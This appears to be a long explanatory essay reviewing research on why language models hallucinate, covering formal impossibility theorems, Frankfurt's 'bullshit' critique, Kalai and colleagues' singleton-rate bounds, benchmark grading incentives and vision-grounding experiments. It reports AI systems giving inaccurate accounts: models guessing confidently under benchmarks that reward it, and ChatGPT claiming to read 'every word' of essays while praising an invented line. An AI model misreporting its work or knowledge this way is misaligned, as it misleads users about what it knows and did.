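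Bouyamourn's first theorem is that the most probable string isn't guaranteed to be true. The proof starts with any output ŷ and two valuations, one on which ŷ is true and one on which it is false. The model observes neither valuation, so it outputs ŷ in both cases. If ŷ is false in the actual world, the model has produced a falsehood.

The second theorem is that a model's output is still not guaranteed to be true when every sentence in the training corpus is true. Suppose the model outputs a sentence ŷ, which describes a state that no sentence in the corpus describes. Then two valuations exist that agree on the whole corpus but disagree about ŷ. The model outputs ŷ whichever valuation is correct, and ŷ is false on one of them. Bouyamourn points out that the ability to produce new sentences, usually considered a strength of language models, makes such errors more likely. A new sentence can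 be very similar to true ones without meaning the same as any of them.

The birthday test fits the second theorem well. Even if a corpus contained only true sentences about other people's birthdays, Kalai's birthday could still be any day of the year.

### How much do the theorems prove?

The theorems show only that a model's answers aren't guaranteed to be true. Bouyamourn says explicitly that the theorems don't mean models always hallucinate. Both a model that is wrong once in a billion answers and one that is always wrong lack this guarantee, so we can't use the theorems to predict how often a model will hallucinate, or to explain why it would get the capital of Spain right and Kalai's birthday wrong.

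There is also a problem with how the proofs treat the corpus. They rely on this equation, which holds for every valuation V:

f̂(x | C, P, V) = f̂(x | C, P)

This is true once the corpus is fixed, because the model's probabilities are calculated from the corpus. But real corpora depend on the world. If Trump had won in 2020, newspapers would have printed different stories, and a model trained on them would have learned different probabilities. To show that text can't identify the truth, one would have to show that the same text was equally likely either way:

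p(C | V) = p(C | V′)

For an event as widely reported as a presidential election, that is clearly false.

A small example shows how much text can reveal. Suppose we start out thinking that Biden and Trump are equally likely to have won. Ten people report the result independently, and each has an 80% chance of being right. Eight of them name Biden and two name Trump. The odds that Biden won are then:

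(0.8 / 0.2)⁸⁻² = 4⁶ = 4,096 to 1

This works only if the reports are independent. If eight were copies of one report and two were copies of another, the odds would be even.

We also had to assume that the writers are usually right. If each had only a 20% chance of being right, the same ten reports would favour Trump by 4,096 to 1. I think this is the part of Bouyamourn's argument that is still correct. We can't tell from text what is true without some assumption about how reliable its authors are. People who read newspapers make the same assumption, but they can check some reports against what they have seen, while a text-only model can only compare reports with one another.

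However, nothing in the proofs is specific to text. If we fix a collection of photographs and vary everything they don't show, a model trained on the photographs will also give the same outputs in every case. Bouyamourn does prove that a model with sensors can be entirely factual, but only by assuming a perceptual "oracle" that is never wrong about what is true. He proves a similar result for a model that checks its output against a perfectly accurate set of sentences. In both cases, the guarantee comes from assuming perfect evidence.

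### Evidential closure

Bouyamourn proposes *evidential closure* as a solution, which requires every output to mean the same as some claim the model has evidence for. On this account, two sentences mean the same if they are true in exactly the same circumstances. A model that meets the evidential closure requirement is *faithful* to its evidence, and if that evidence is also correct, the model is *factual*.

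Bouyamourn suggests a procedure called Learn-Babble-Prune:

1. Learn: collect a set of verified sentences, for example from an online encyclopedia, and add their paraphrases.
2. Babble: have a language model generate an answer.
3. Prune: print the answer if it is in the set, and otherwise print "I don't know."

Given an evidence set without Kalai's birthday, this system would abstain instead of printing "03-07".

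The restriction is severe because it rules out even simple inferences. If the set contains "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and "Spain is in Europe", the system couldn't print "Madrid is in Europe", which follows from the two sentences together but isn't a paraphrase of either. Bouyamourn accepts that such a system can print only what it can verify, and leaves sentences that combine several facts to future work. Bouyamourn doesn't test the proposal experimentally.

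Bouyamourn's framework is still useful for separating reference from knowledge. A model given the reference map R but no evidence would connect "Kalai was born on 3 July" to the right possible state of the world, but it could not determine whether the world is in that state. A model given the evidence set but no reference map could still reject the sentence by comparing it with other sentences, even if nothing in the system connected the name "Kalai" to Kalai. So even in this framework, a system can avoid this hallucination without referential grounding of its own.

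Bouyamourn answers that the encyclopedia's writers had already observed the world and described it in words. That's true, but the people who wrote a model's training text did the same. The encyclopedia helps because someone has verified it and because the system prints nothing that isn't in it.

### Does the model need to aim at the truth?

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote about an election, not for working out who won, even if the training text is strong evidence about the winner. Hicks, Humphries and Slater therefore describe ChatGPT's output as "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense.

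Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes a passage in which Frankfurt says that a lie misrepresents the facts or the speaker's beliefs about them. A bullshitter may misrepresent neither, but he does misrepresent "his enterprise", or what he is up to. For example, a student who hasn't done the reading may talk confidently in a seminar, and even say some true things, just to seem prepared.

Hicks and colleagues distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, whether or not it has intentions. Without intentions, it can't intend to tell the truth. Any intentions it does have come from its design, and its designers built it to produce convincing text rather than accurate text.

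"ChatGPT is bullshit" is more tentative about hard bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. If ChatGPT's function counts as something like an intention, then it intends to pass for an ordinary speaker with beliefs and something to say, which would mislead people in this way.

Hicks and colleagues argue that the same process produces ChatGPT's true and false statements, so nothing unusual has happened when its output is false. They conclude that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when it is right. This makes it harder to explain hallucination by indifference to truth, because the model is as indifferent when it outputs the correct answer "Madrid" as when it outputs the wrong answer "03-07". They accept that an indifferent system can do better than chance, because ChatGPT imitates what people write and people are right more often than not.

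A condition that is always present can still be part of a cause. Every room contains oxygen, including rooms that aren't on fire, but a fire can't burn without oxygen. So we should ask whether a model that did aim at the truth would stop producing falsehoods.

In an experiment on common misconceptions by Stephanie Lin and colleagues, attributing the answers to a careful professor made a model more truthful without giving it any facts about the questions, so it must already have been able to answer some of them truthfully. But 42% of its answers still weren't truthful. Imitating a careful author is only a rough substitute for having an aim, so this result doesn't measure exactly how much an aim would help.

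In the birthday test, aiming to tell the truth wouldn't have given the model the date. An honest person who didn't know it would say so, and the prompt invited the model to do the same. So I think indifference to truth better explains why a model doesn't abstain than why it lacks a fact. But even an honest speaker, such as a patient who confabulates, can tell a false story instead of abstaining if they don't recognise that they don't know.

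A system can also be accurate without aiming to tell the truth. Calculators are accurate because engineers reject designs that give wrong answers. Post-training could likewise favour true statements without giving the model that aim. Hicks and colleagues claim that ChatGPT's design favours convincing text over accurate text. This fits pretraining better than post-training, where developers often try to reduce hallucinations as well as make answers more appealing.

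### Is "bullshit" the right word?

Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT is not bullshit* objects that the argument misunderstands both Frankfurt's philosophy and the technology, and stresses that Frankfurt's project was moral. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* also objects to applying Frankfurt's category to ChatGPT. One could develop this objection by pointing out that the student in the seminar could have cared about the truth and didn't, while a system that can't care about anything isn't indifferent in that sense.

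Hicks and colleagues anticipate part of this, admitting that a rock can't care about the truth either and that it would be absurd to call a rock a bullshitter. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like statements, and that its design makes this text convincing. This explains why "bullshitter" might suit ChatGPT better than a rock, but it also makes the charge less like the one Frankfurt brought against people.

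Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, asks the more practical question of when it is a good idea to call bullshit on an AI program. The choice of word may affect whom people blame and how much they trust a chatbot, but it doesn't change the explanation of false statements, which depends on how training shapes the output.

### Are models designed to hallucinate?

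Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, trace hallucination to the transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. They call it a "coherence engine" because four things push it towards text that hangs together, whether or not the text is true:

- It generates text by adding one token after another, so it always has to continue.
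- Its attention mechanism makes each new token fit the tokens before it.
- Its training rewards text that resembles human writing.
- Post-training rewards polished, complete answers and penalises refusals.

Ackermann and Emanuilov combine this with the philosopher Martin Heidegger's idea that people understand things as part of a world in which time passes, objects have uses and some things matter more than others. In a transformer, tokens are related only to other tokens. They call such a system "flat", because nothing in it rules out a continuation that makes sense as language but is impossible in the world.

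In the paper's main example, a user tells a model that Aristotle learned important lessons from Galileo and asks how this influenced his philosophy. The model may respond with a fluent account of how Galileo's telescope shaped Aristotle's view of the heavens, although Aristotle died almost 1,900 years before Galileo was born. The answer is coherent because Aristotle, Galileo and astronomy often appear together in text.

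Ackermann and Emanuilov acknowledge that the same model often gives the right dates when asked for them directly. This weakens their explanation, because it means the model had the information it needed but didn't use it to reject the premise. They also acknowledge that newer models are less likely to make this mistake, but attribute the improvement to added checks that mask the underlying problem. It's hard to see what result could count against their account if they take errors as evidence of the problem and attribute correct answers to masking.

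They also claim that a transformer has no option to decline. It must produce a next token, but "I don't know" consists of tokens too, and training can make those tokens more or less likely. Developers choose whether to penalise refusals, and doing so could lead to false answers even in a model with good grounding.

### Can a meaningless sentence be false?

People who think that models lack communicative intent sometimes conclude both that the models' outputs mean nothing and that they are often false. These views are difficult to hold together, because an output must mean something to be false. If "03-07" means nothing, it isn't a wrong answer, any more than a crack in a rock is. So calling an output a hallucination seems to grant that it has a meaning.

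Stone and Stojnić make this argument with another part of Amanda Guinzburg's conversation with ChatGPT. Guinzburg asked whether it was really reading her essays. It replied that it was reading "every word", and praised a line she had never written, which described Instagram as "a collective adolescent breakdown". We can call this a fabrication only if we take the reply to be about her essay and to attribute those words to her. Stone and Stojnić add that anyone who criticises the quotation as invented accepts that a more successful reply could have referred to a real one.

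A critic could avoid attributing meaning to ChatGPT's text by saying only that readers tend to *understand* it as a false description. Stone and Stojnić find this cumbersome, and they worry that the same reasoning would imply that much of what people say only seems to have meaning. They imagine a doctor who writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to remind a child about a school test, but accidentally sends the message to a nurse. The nurse gives a patient a medical test, and can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions.

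This example is less convincing than Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example of a person who says "rats" instead of "cats" by mistake. The doctor did intend to communicate something, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that the message was about the school test and that the nurse misunderstood it. The person who said "rats" did not intend to say anything about rats, yet most people would still call the sentence false.

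Hattiangadi and Schoubye can best reply by using their idea of ersatz meaning, the meaning readers supply by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the words. They already say that a chatbot's sentence about flying bats would be obviously false if the reader took "bat" to mean sports equipment. So they can define a hallucination as an output that is false on the reading a reasonable person would give it. The output isn't false in itself, but someone who believes it on that reading forms a false belief, which is the harm people usually worry about.

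This reply needs some limit on how readers can interpret an output. Hattiangadi and Schoubye recommend choosing the interpretation that is likely to benefit the reader most, for example by leading to true beliefs. Without a limit, Kalai could read "03-07" as his actual birthday, which is in autumn, and there would be no hallucination. To avoid this, the reader has to pretend that the writer was following ordinary conventions, under which the answer means 3 July and is false.

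With that limit, their view leads to the same conclusion as Stone and Stojnić's in clear cases. Ambiguous cases are different, because the text might be false on one reader's interpretation and true on another's. If a model described Sita seeing Maya and added "She was wearing her red glasses", whether it had hallucinated could depend on which woman the reader took "she" to be. This makes hallucinations harder to count, but it isn't a contradiction.

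So Hattiangadi and Schoubye can call outputs hallucinations without giving up their claim that the outputs are meaningless. But they can't explain a hallucination by saying that the output has no meaning of its own. On their view, the output "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has none either, yet it is true when readers interpret it in the ordinary way. The explanation has to be something that differs between the two cases, such as how often the training text mentions Spain's capital and Kalai's birthday.

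## What explains hallucination without appeal to grounding?

Many web pages give the capital of Spain, and few if any give Adam Kalai's birthday. Several researchers think this difference explains much of why a model gets the capital right and the birthday wrong. Their explanations don't depend on whether the model means anything by its words or whether the words refer to anything.

### Why a good predictor makes things up

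In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) consider a sentence saying that someone called Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. People write many sentences like this, so a model that predicts text well has to give them some probability. That is useful in a phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna". But if the model writes such a sentence itself, filling in a person, a meal and a day, the sentence will almost certainly be false.

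Kalai and Vempala call facts like this arbitrary, because no rule connects them to other facts. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example that *The Shining* came out in 1977, which a model can learn only from text that states it. That 572 is less than 120,523 is a systematic fact, because a model can learn the rule and apply it to new numbers. Kalai and Vempala's argument covers only arbitrary facts.

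The argument also requires the model to be calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, in Kalai and Vempala's sense, if the statements it generates with a given probability occur in real text with that same probability, on average. Pretraining tends to produce calibration because if a model gave some group of statements too much probability, lowering that probability would improve its predictions, and training keeps making improvements of this kind. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

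Calibration doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster who gives the yearly average every day is calibrated too. Kalai and Vempala proved that for arbitrary facts it can even guarantee errors. With at least 99% probability:

hallucination rate ≥ m − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, and m is the number of facts that appear exactly once in them, divided by n. If half of all posts about lunch contain a fact that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model should hallucinate in about half of the lunch posts it generates.

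The term with 300 in it is negligible for lunches, because there are vastly more false combinations of people, meals and places than true ones. For birthdays the term is 300/364, or 0.82, because each person has one right date and only 364 wrong ones, and the bound is almost useless. The theorem also leaves out prompts and the option of answering "I don't know".

### Is it valid?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) remove these limitations in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid statements and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid statements.

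They then imagine a quiz called "Is it valid?". Half of its questions show a statement from real text, and the other half show an error picked at random from E. The task is to tell which is which. Any language model can serve as a quiz-taker if we count a statement as accepted when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues proved that:

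err ≥ 2 × err_quiz − |V|/|E| − δ

On the left is the rate at which the model generates errors, and err_quiz is the share of quiz questions it gets wrong. The factor of two comes from the two ways to get a question wrong:

- *Accepting an error.* Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the quiz. To accept it, the model must give it a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates that error more than twice as often as it comes up in the quiz.
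- *Rejecting a valid statement.* Suppose 10% of real text falls below the threshold. Real text is only half of the quiz, so this costs the model 5% of the questions. A calibrated model also generates statements from below the threshold about 10% of the time, and nearly all of these are false, because errors far outnumber valid statements there.

The two correction terms are needed because this reasoning is approximate. The first, |V|/|E|, is an upper bound on the total probability of valid statements below the threshold. The second, δ, measures miscalibration, the difference between how often the model generates statements above the threshold and how often they occur in real text.

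For example, suppose one person's birthday is missing from the training data, and ignore abstention for now. A model with no information about the birthday gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half of the quiz wrong. It accepts nothing, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that guesses at random is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

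The theorem shows that whatever makes valid statements hard to recognise also makes a calibrated model generate errors. Models rarely misspell words because correct spelling follows patterns, but they are likely to get a person's birthday wrong if the training data doesn't mention it, since there is no pattern from which to infer it.

Sometimes there is a pattern but the model is too crude to capture it. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts each word from the previous two. When a sentence that began with "She" or "He" reaches "completely out of", the pronoun is no longer in the model's input, so if both are equally common, it will choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time. They similarly explain why DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK. It receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in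 words before it answers, spelled the word out first and correctly counted one D.

### Facts that appear only once

To predict how often a model will err on arbitrary facts, we need to know how many facts its training data miss. Alan Turing found a way to estimate how much a sample misses. Suppose a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies, and 200 of them are the only ones of their species in the net. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 200/1,000, or 20%.

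The same reasoning works for birthdays. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthdays appear nowhere else in the data. The singleton rate is 20%, so about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays are not in the data. A calibrated base model will still produce dates for these people, and nearly all the dates will be wrong. If we ask it about birthdays in the same proportions as people write about them, it should get about 20% or more of them wrong.

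Kalai and colleagues' exact bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training statements and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, 2/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.5%, far less than the 82% in the earlier theorem. The third term allows for an unlucky sample. With 1,000 statements it is about 2.4, so nothing is guaranteed and the 20% is just an estimate. With 100 million statements and the same singleton rate, the guaranteed minimum is about 18%, minus any miscalibration.

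Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated algorithm that memorises every birthday it has seen and picks random dates for everyone else. It is right about all 200 people whose birthdays appear once, but its error rate is still close to 20% because of the people whose birthdays it hasn't seen. The number of facts that appear once matters because it indicates how many others don't appear at all.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't eliminate hallucination. A calibrated model abstains about as often as the people who wrote the text, and people write "I don't know" when they lack a fact themselves, which may not be the cases where the model lacks it.

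### What would change the bound?

Labelling every sentence in the training data with its author's intent wouldn't lower the bound of about 20%. The theorem already assumes that all the sentences are true, so a label such as "sincere report" would add nothing. The proof relies on an unmentioned person's birthday being independent of everything the learner has received, and labels on sentences about other people don't change that.

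In a summary on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to learning from photographs of pets. If people label millions of photographs "cat" or "dog", an algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs. If they label each photograph with the pet's birthday instead, no algorithm can work out a new pet's birthday, even though every label is correct and every photograph shows a real animal.

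The theorem applies to any model fitted to a distribution of examples, including multimodal ones, so the problem is not specific to text. A photograph of Kalai doesn't show his birthday, even though it connects a model to him in a way that text doesn't.

More data would help if it were newly sampled. Suppose a second batch brings the total to 2,000 statements, repeats many of the rare dates and leaves only 100 that appear once. The singleton rate falls from 20% to 5%, and the estimated minimum falls with it. Copying the 200 rare statements would also reduce the singleton rate, but it would break the theorem's assumption that the statements are independent samples, and it would add no information about people the data never mention.

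A model that lacks someone's birthday does lack epistemic grounding for it, but the theorem makes no assumption about referential grounding or communicative intent.

### Why does post-training leave so much guessing?

A model can avoid errors by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". It never hallucinates, so hallucination is inevitable only for calibrated base models. Since post-training can change when a model abstains, we need another explanation for why chat assistants still guess.

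Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect to score:

p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). The table shows the expected score for a blind guess at a birthday and for an answer that is 60% likely to be right.

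| Score for a wrong answer | Blind guess at a birthday | Answer 60% likely to be right | "I don't know" | Answering pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003 | 0.6 | 0 | 0% |
| −1 | −0.995 | 0.2 | 0 | 50% |
| −3 | −2.989 | −0.6 | 0 | 75% |

If a benchmark doesn't penalize wrong answers, even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined generally give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer with factual errors. Developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by their benchmark scores, so they may end up selecting models that guess.

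Results from OpenAI's own models show how much an accuracy score can leave out. SimpleQA is a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI published results for two small models, o4-mini and a later one from the GPT-5 family. Kalai and colleagues then reran the test, first with the questions alone and then with an added statement that wrong answers carried no penalty.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
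|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published results | GPT-5-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| Second run, plain questions | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Second run, told that errors carry no penalty | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but in the second run it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. If a point were deducted for each wrong answer, GPT-5-mini would average −0.05 and o4-mini −0.56. The last two rows suggest that the models have about the same knowledge. When there was no penalty for guessing, GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining and was wrong almost as often as o4-mini. So the difference in their error rates on the plain questions comes mostly from when they abstain.

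These results don't show that benchmarks made o4-mini guess. A direct test would require training the same model under two grading rules and comparing the results. Kalai and colleagues did show how a grading rule can discourage an improvement. They had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change. With one point off for each wrong answer, the same change raised the model's average score from 0.43 to 0.52.

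They propose that benchmark questions should state the penalty for a wrong answer, as some school exams do. When the penalty was stated, the consistency check improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested, including zero. Without the check, all four scored below zero when each error lost 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but they were still overconfident.

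### How a model might recognise what it doesn't know

To abstain at the right moments, a model needs some internal sign that it lacks a fact. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for one using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into separate features. They found features that indicate whether the model recognises a name, such as an athlete's or a film's.

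Ferrando and colleagues found these features using a model that had only been pretrained, but changing them also affected whether the chat version refused to answer. They suggest that post-training used an existing mechanism. In a preliminary analysis, they found that the features interfere with the attention heads that normally carry facts about the named person or thing to the end of the prompt.

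This would fit the account of calibration well. A base model may encode that a name is unfamiliar, but pretraining doesn't train it to abstain more often than abstentions occur in the text it predicts. Post-training can train it to abstain more often.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported a related mechanism in Claude. Claude declines to answer by default, and features for familiar names switch that default off. This mechanism could fail when the name is familiar but the fact isn't. Kalai's name appears on many papers, but his birthday appears on few pages, if any, so his name could switch off the refusal even if the model had no date to report. That would explain the answer "03-07", though neither group studied DeepSeek-V3, which produced it.

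### Errors from limited memory

Publications are a problem for the singleton account. Authors list their papers on websites and CVs, and other people cite them, so Kalai and Vempala expected few references to appear only once. They concluded that there was no statistical reason for a model to invent references. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala mention a court that fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting legal research with cases that didn't exist.

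Kalai and Vempala suggested that a model may not have the capacity to store so many titles. Guo and Li (2026) developed this idea into a theory in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*. They assume perfect training data that contain every fact, so anything else the model accepts is false. The model only has to record which statements were in the data, but its memory is limited.

A doorman whose notebook is too small for the full guest list has a similar problem. If he writes down only each guest's initials, he will admit every guest and turn away most strangers, but he will also admit any stranger whose initials match a guest's, and he will be as sure about them as about the real guests. If he writes down full names instead, he will have to leave some out and turn away people who were invited.

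Guo and Li scored a model's confidence in claims with a logarithmic penalty, like the one used in pretraining. They proved that, when facts are rare among plausible claims, the optimal model with limited memory gives high confidence to every fact, no confidence to most falsehoods, and the same high confidence to the remaining falsehoods.

For a model that accepts every fact and a share ε of falsehoods, the memory needed per fact is:

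log₂(1/ε) bits

To accept only one falsehood in a hundred, a model needs about 6.6 bits of storage per fact. One in a thousand takes about 10. Each halving of the error rate takes another bit for every fact, so removing the last few errors takes a lot of storage. Even a low rate can leave many errors when there are far more falsehoods than facts. If a model accepted 1% of wrong birthdays, it would accept between three and four wrong dates for each person, along with the right one.

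Guo and Li found the predicted pattern in small models trained on random strings, and in larger pretrained models that they trained further on invented ID numbers and real book numbers (ISBNs). They argue that a model with billions of parameters has less room for book titles than its size suggests, because grammar and reasoning compete for the same capacity and do more to improve its predictions.

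The theory could therefore explain why models invent references even when the real ones appear many times in the training data. The proof is about judging whether a given claim is true, so it is less clear how closely the theory describes what happens when a model writes an answer. The theory also suggests that abstention helps less, because a model with a fixed amount of memory can reduce its false answers only by rejecting more of the facts it was supposed to remember.

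### Objections to the statistical account

In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) looked for the weakest condition that leads to hallucination in Kalai and Vempala's framework. They found that a model only has to give some probability to statements outside its training data, which they call innovation. It doesn't have to be calibrated. If the model spreads this probability over many new statements, which they call scattering, most of them will be false because facts are rare. If it concentrates the probability on one, which they call spiking, that statement will probably be false too, because the model can't distinguish true new statements from false ones.

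This makes the result more general, but also shows how much it depends on the framework's assumptions. As Das and Srivastava point out, the framework does not define truth by what sentences mean. It counts a statement as a fact if it could have come from the same source as the training data, and treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be facts. That is reasonable for statements about lunches, but a model that has read "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and "Spain is in Europe" has good reason to prefer "Madrid is in Europe" to "Madrid is in Asia", even if it has never seen either. The more a model can infer in this way, the less the theorem applies to it.

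Das and Srivastava also trained very simple models, which predict each word from the few before it, on 2,350 customer reviews. They then asked people and language models whether the generated texts could be reviews. The share of texts judged not to be possible reviews closely tracked the share that were new. However, a text can pass for a review without being true. They also say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models. They add that feedback on a model's outputs could reduce hallucination while still allowing the model to say new things.

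Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, argues that abstention does not solve hallucination. Xu separates errors about facts in the training data, which developers can correct, from errors in generalising to new cases. Someone who has told a system that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x expects it to work out 1 × 2, not to reply "I don't know" because it has no record of that calculation. A system that generalises will sometimes make mistakes, because the future may not resemble the past.

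Kalai and colleagues disagree with Xu less than their conclusions suggest. As Kalai and colleagues say, a system can avoid hallucination by answering only what it has stored, but Xu is right that few people would want to use it. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves a similar trade-off for formal languages, in which a generator allowed to err more often can handle collections of languages that a stricter one can't. None of these arguments establishes how many errors a useful system has to make.

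### Errors about things the model knows

Models also give wrong answers even when they have learned the right ones. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked a model whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart was the musician who had recorded for Warner Bros. but had not been associated with an act called the All-Stars. Both men fit the first clue, but the model chose Clapton, whom the second clue rules out.

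Tong and colleagues suggest that "Warner Bros. Records" was more strongly associated with Clapton in the training text, and that this outweighed the word "not". To test whether frequency can have this effect, they invented 50 pairs of people and trained three models further on facts about them, varying how often they repeated one fact. The more often they repeated it, the more the models' later answers favoured the person it described. On their scale, the effect rose from 0.013 to 0.564 in one model, but only from 0.002 to 0.064 in another.

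Frequency can thus cause errors as well as prevent them. A model may never have learned a rare fact, and a common association can override a fact it did learn. Such an override could also explain why the model accepted that Aristotle had learned from Galileo, even though it could give the dates that made this impossible. The singleton rate can't predict errors like these, because it depends on how often facts appear and not on the associations that compete with them.

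### Does missing intent predict the same errors?

A lack of communicative intent would affect every question, so it alone gives no reason to expect more errors about Kalai's birthday than about Einstein's. Yet Kalai and colleagues report that models seldom get Einstein's birthday or the capitals of countries wrong, as their account predicts. They support this mostly with examples rather than measurements of how the error rate changes as facts become rarer. They also cite experiments by Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns that largely confirm the link between hallucination and the singleton rate.

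How often a fact appears in the training text would matter just as much for a model with intentions as for one without. Someone who blames missing intent could reply that a model with no aims outputs whatever its training text makes likely, which is usually right for Einstein and wrong for Kalai. This predicts the pattern, but only by relying on how often the facts appear.

Intent seems more relevant to whether a model abstains, but the results for GPT-5-mini show that a sentence about grading can almost eliminate abstention. It is hard to say whether this supports Kalai and colleagues or Hicks, Humphries and Slater, who argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth. Rewarding right answers without penalising wrong ones tends to produce a system that behaves as if it didn't care about being wrong. The two accounts may describe the same behaviour, one in terms of how training produced it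 and the other in terms of what the system aims at, but Kalai and colleagues' account includes a remedy that developers can test.

The statistical account is also incomplete. The singleton bound applies to calibrated base models, and post-training makes models less calibrated, so we can't use the bound to predict how often a chat assistant will hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues also count any answer that contains a falsehood as one error, so their analysis doesn't distinguish a biography with one wrong date from one that is entirely invented.

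They also exclude mistakes about what the user meant. If someone asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones, nothing in the question or answer shows the mistake. To count this as an error, the theory would have to include the user's intent.

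## Does training on images or sound, or access to documents, reduce hallucination?

If language models hallucinate because nothing connects their words to the world, training them on pictures or sound should reduce hallucination. A modest version of this account predicts only fewer mistakes about what a picture shows, while an ambitious version predicts fewer false statements in general, even about things no picture shows, such as Adam Kalai's birthday.

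The argument from missing intent doesn't clearly predict whether training on images will reduce hallucination, because images don't give a model anything to communicate. The statistical account predicts that images will help only with questions they contain information about. It also predicts that a register of births, even though it is only text, will help with questions about birthdays.

### Invented objects in captions

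Photographs make a good first test, because the input contains everything needed to answer correctly. Even so, models that write captions often mention things that aren't in the picture. Anna Rohrbach and colleagues introduced a common measure of this, called CHAIR, in 2018. It uses MSCOCO, a collection of photographs in which people have marked which of 80 kinds of object appear. Software finds the words in a caption that name one of these kinds and compares them with what people marked. The score is:

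CHAIR = invented objects / all objects mentioned

Suppose a caption mentions a table, a chair and a cup, but the photograph shows only the table and the chair. One of the three objects is invented, so the score is 33%. A caption can score well by mentioning very little, so researchers often also report how many of the objects marked in the photograph it mentions.

Several papers had suggested that models invent fewer objects if they learn to connect words to regions of a picture. Engineers also call this grounding, and it is closest to the sensorimotor kind. In *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?*, Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024) doubted the evidence because most of it came from yes/no questions instead of freely written captions, and from MSCOCO pictures, which most of these models had already been trained on.

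They built their own models by connecting an image encoder to three small language models: Llama 3, Phi-3 and Vicuna. The basic versions learned from captions and from yes/no questions about pictures. Other versions also learned one or both of these tasks:

- *Referring expressions.* The model receives a description of something in the picture and outputs the coordinates of a box around it, or receives a box and describes what is inside.
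- *Grounded captioning.* The model writes a caption that includes the coordinates of each object it mentions.

The rest of the training was the same, so any difference in hallucination should come from the added tasks. The models learned to locate objects. With the standard connection between encoder and language model, the versions trained on both tasks placed the box correctly for 71% to 74% of descriptions in one test. But the models still invented objects about as often as those trained without the added tasks. The table shows the share of mentioned objects that were invented in descriptions of pictures from Objects365, a collection the models hadn't trained on.

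| Language model | Basic training | With referring expressions | With grounded captioning | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 14.5% | 12.7% | 13.3% | 12.5% |
| Phi-3 | 13.0% | 13.3% | 13.2% | 12.3% |
| Vicuna | 12.4% | 12.9% | 12.6% | 12.6% |
| Vicuna with a different connector | 15.8% | 15.8% | 14.4% | 16.7% |

Llama 3 improved by two percentage points, but the others showed no consistent change. Adding both tasks lowered the average share across the four rows from 13.9% to 13.5%. Geigle and colleagues conclude that there is no causal link between better object grounding and less hallucination.

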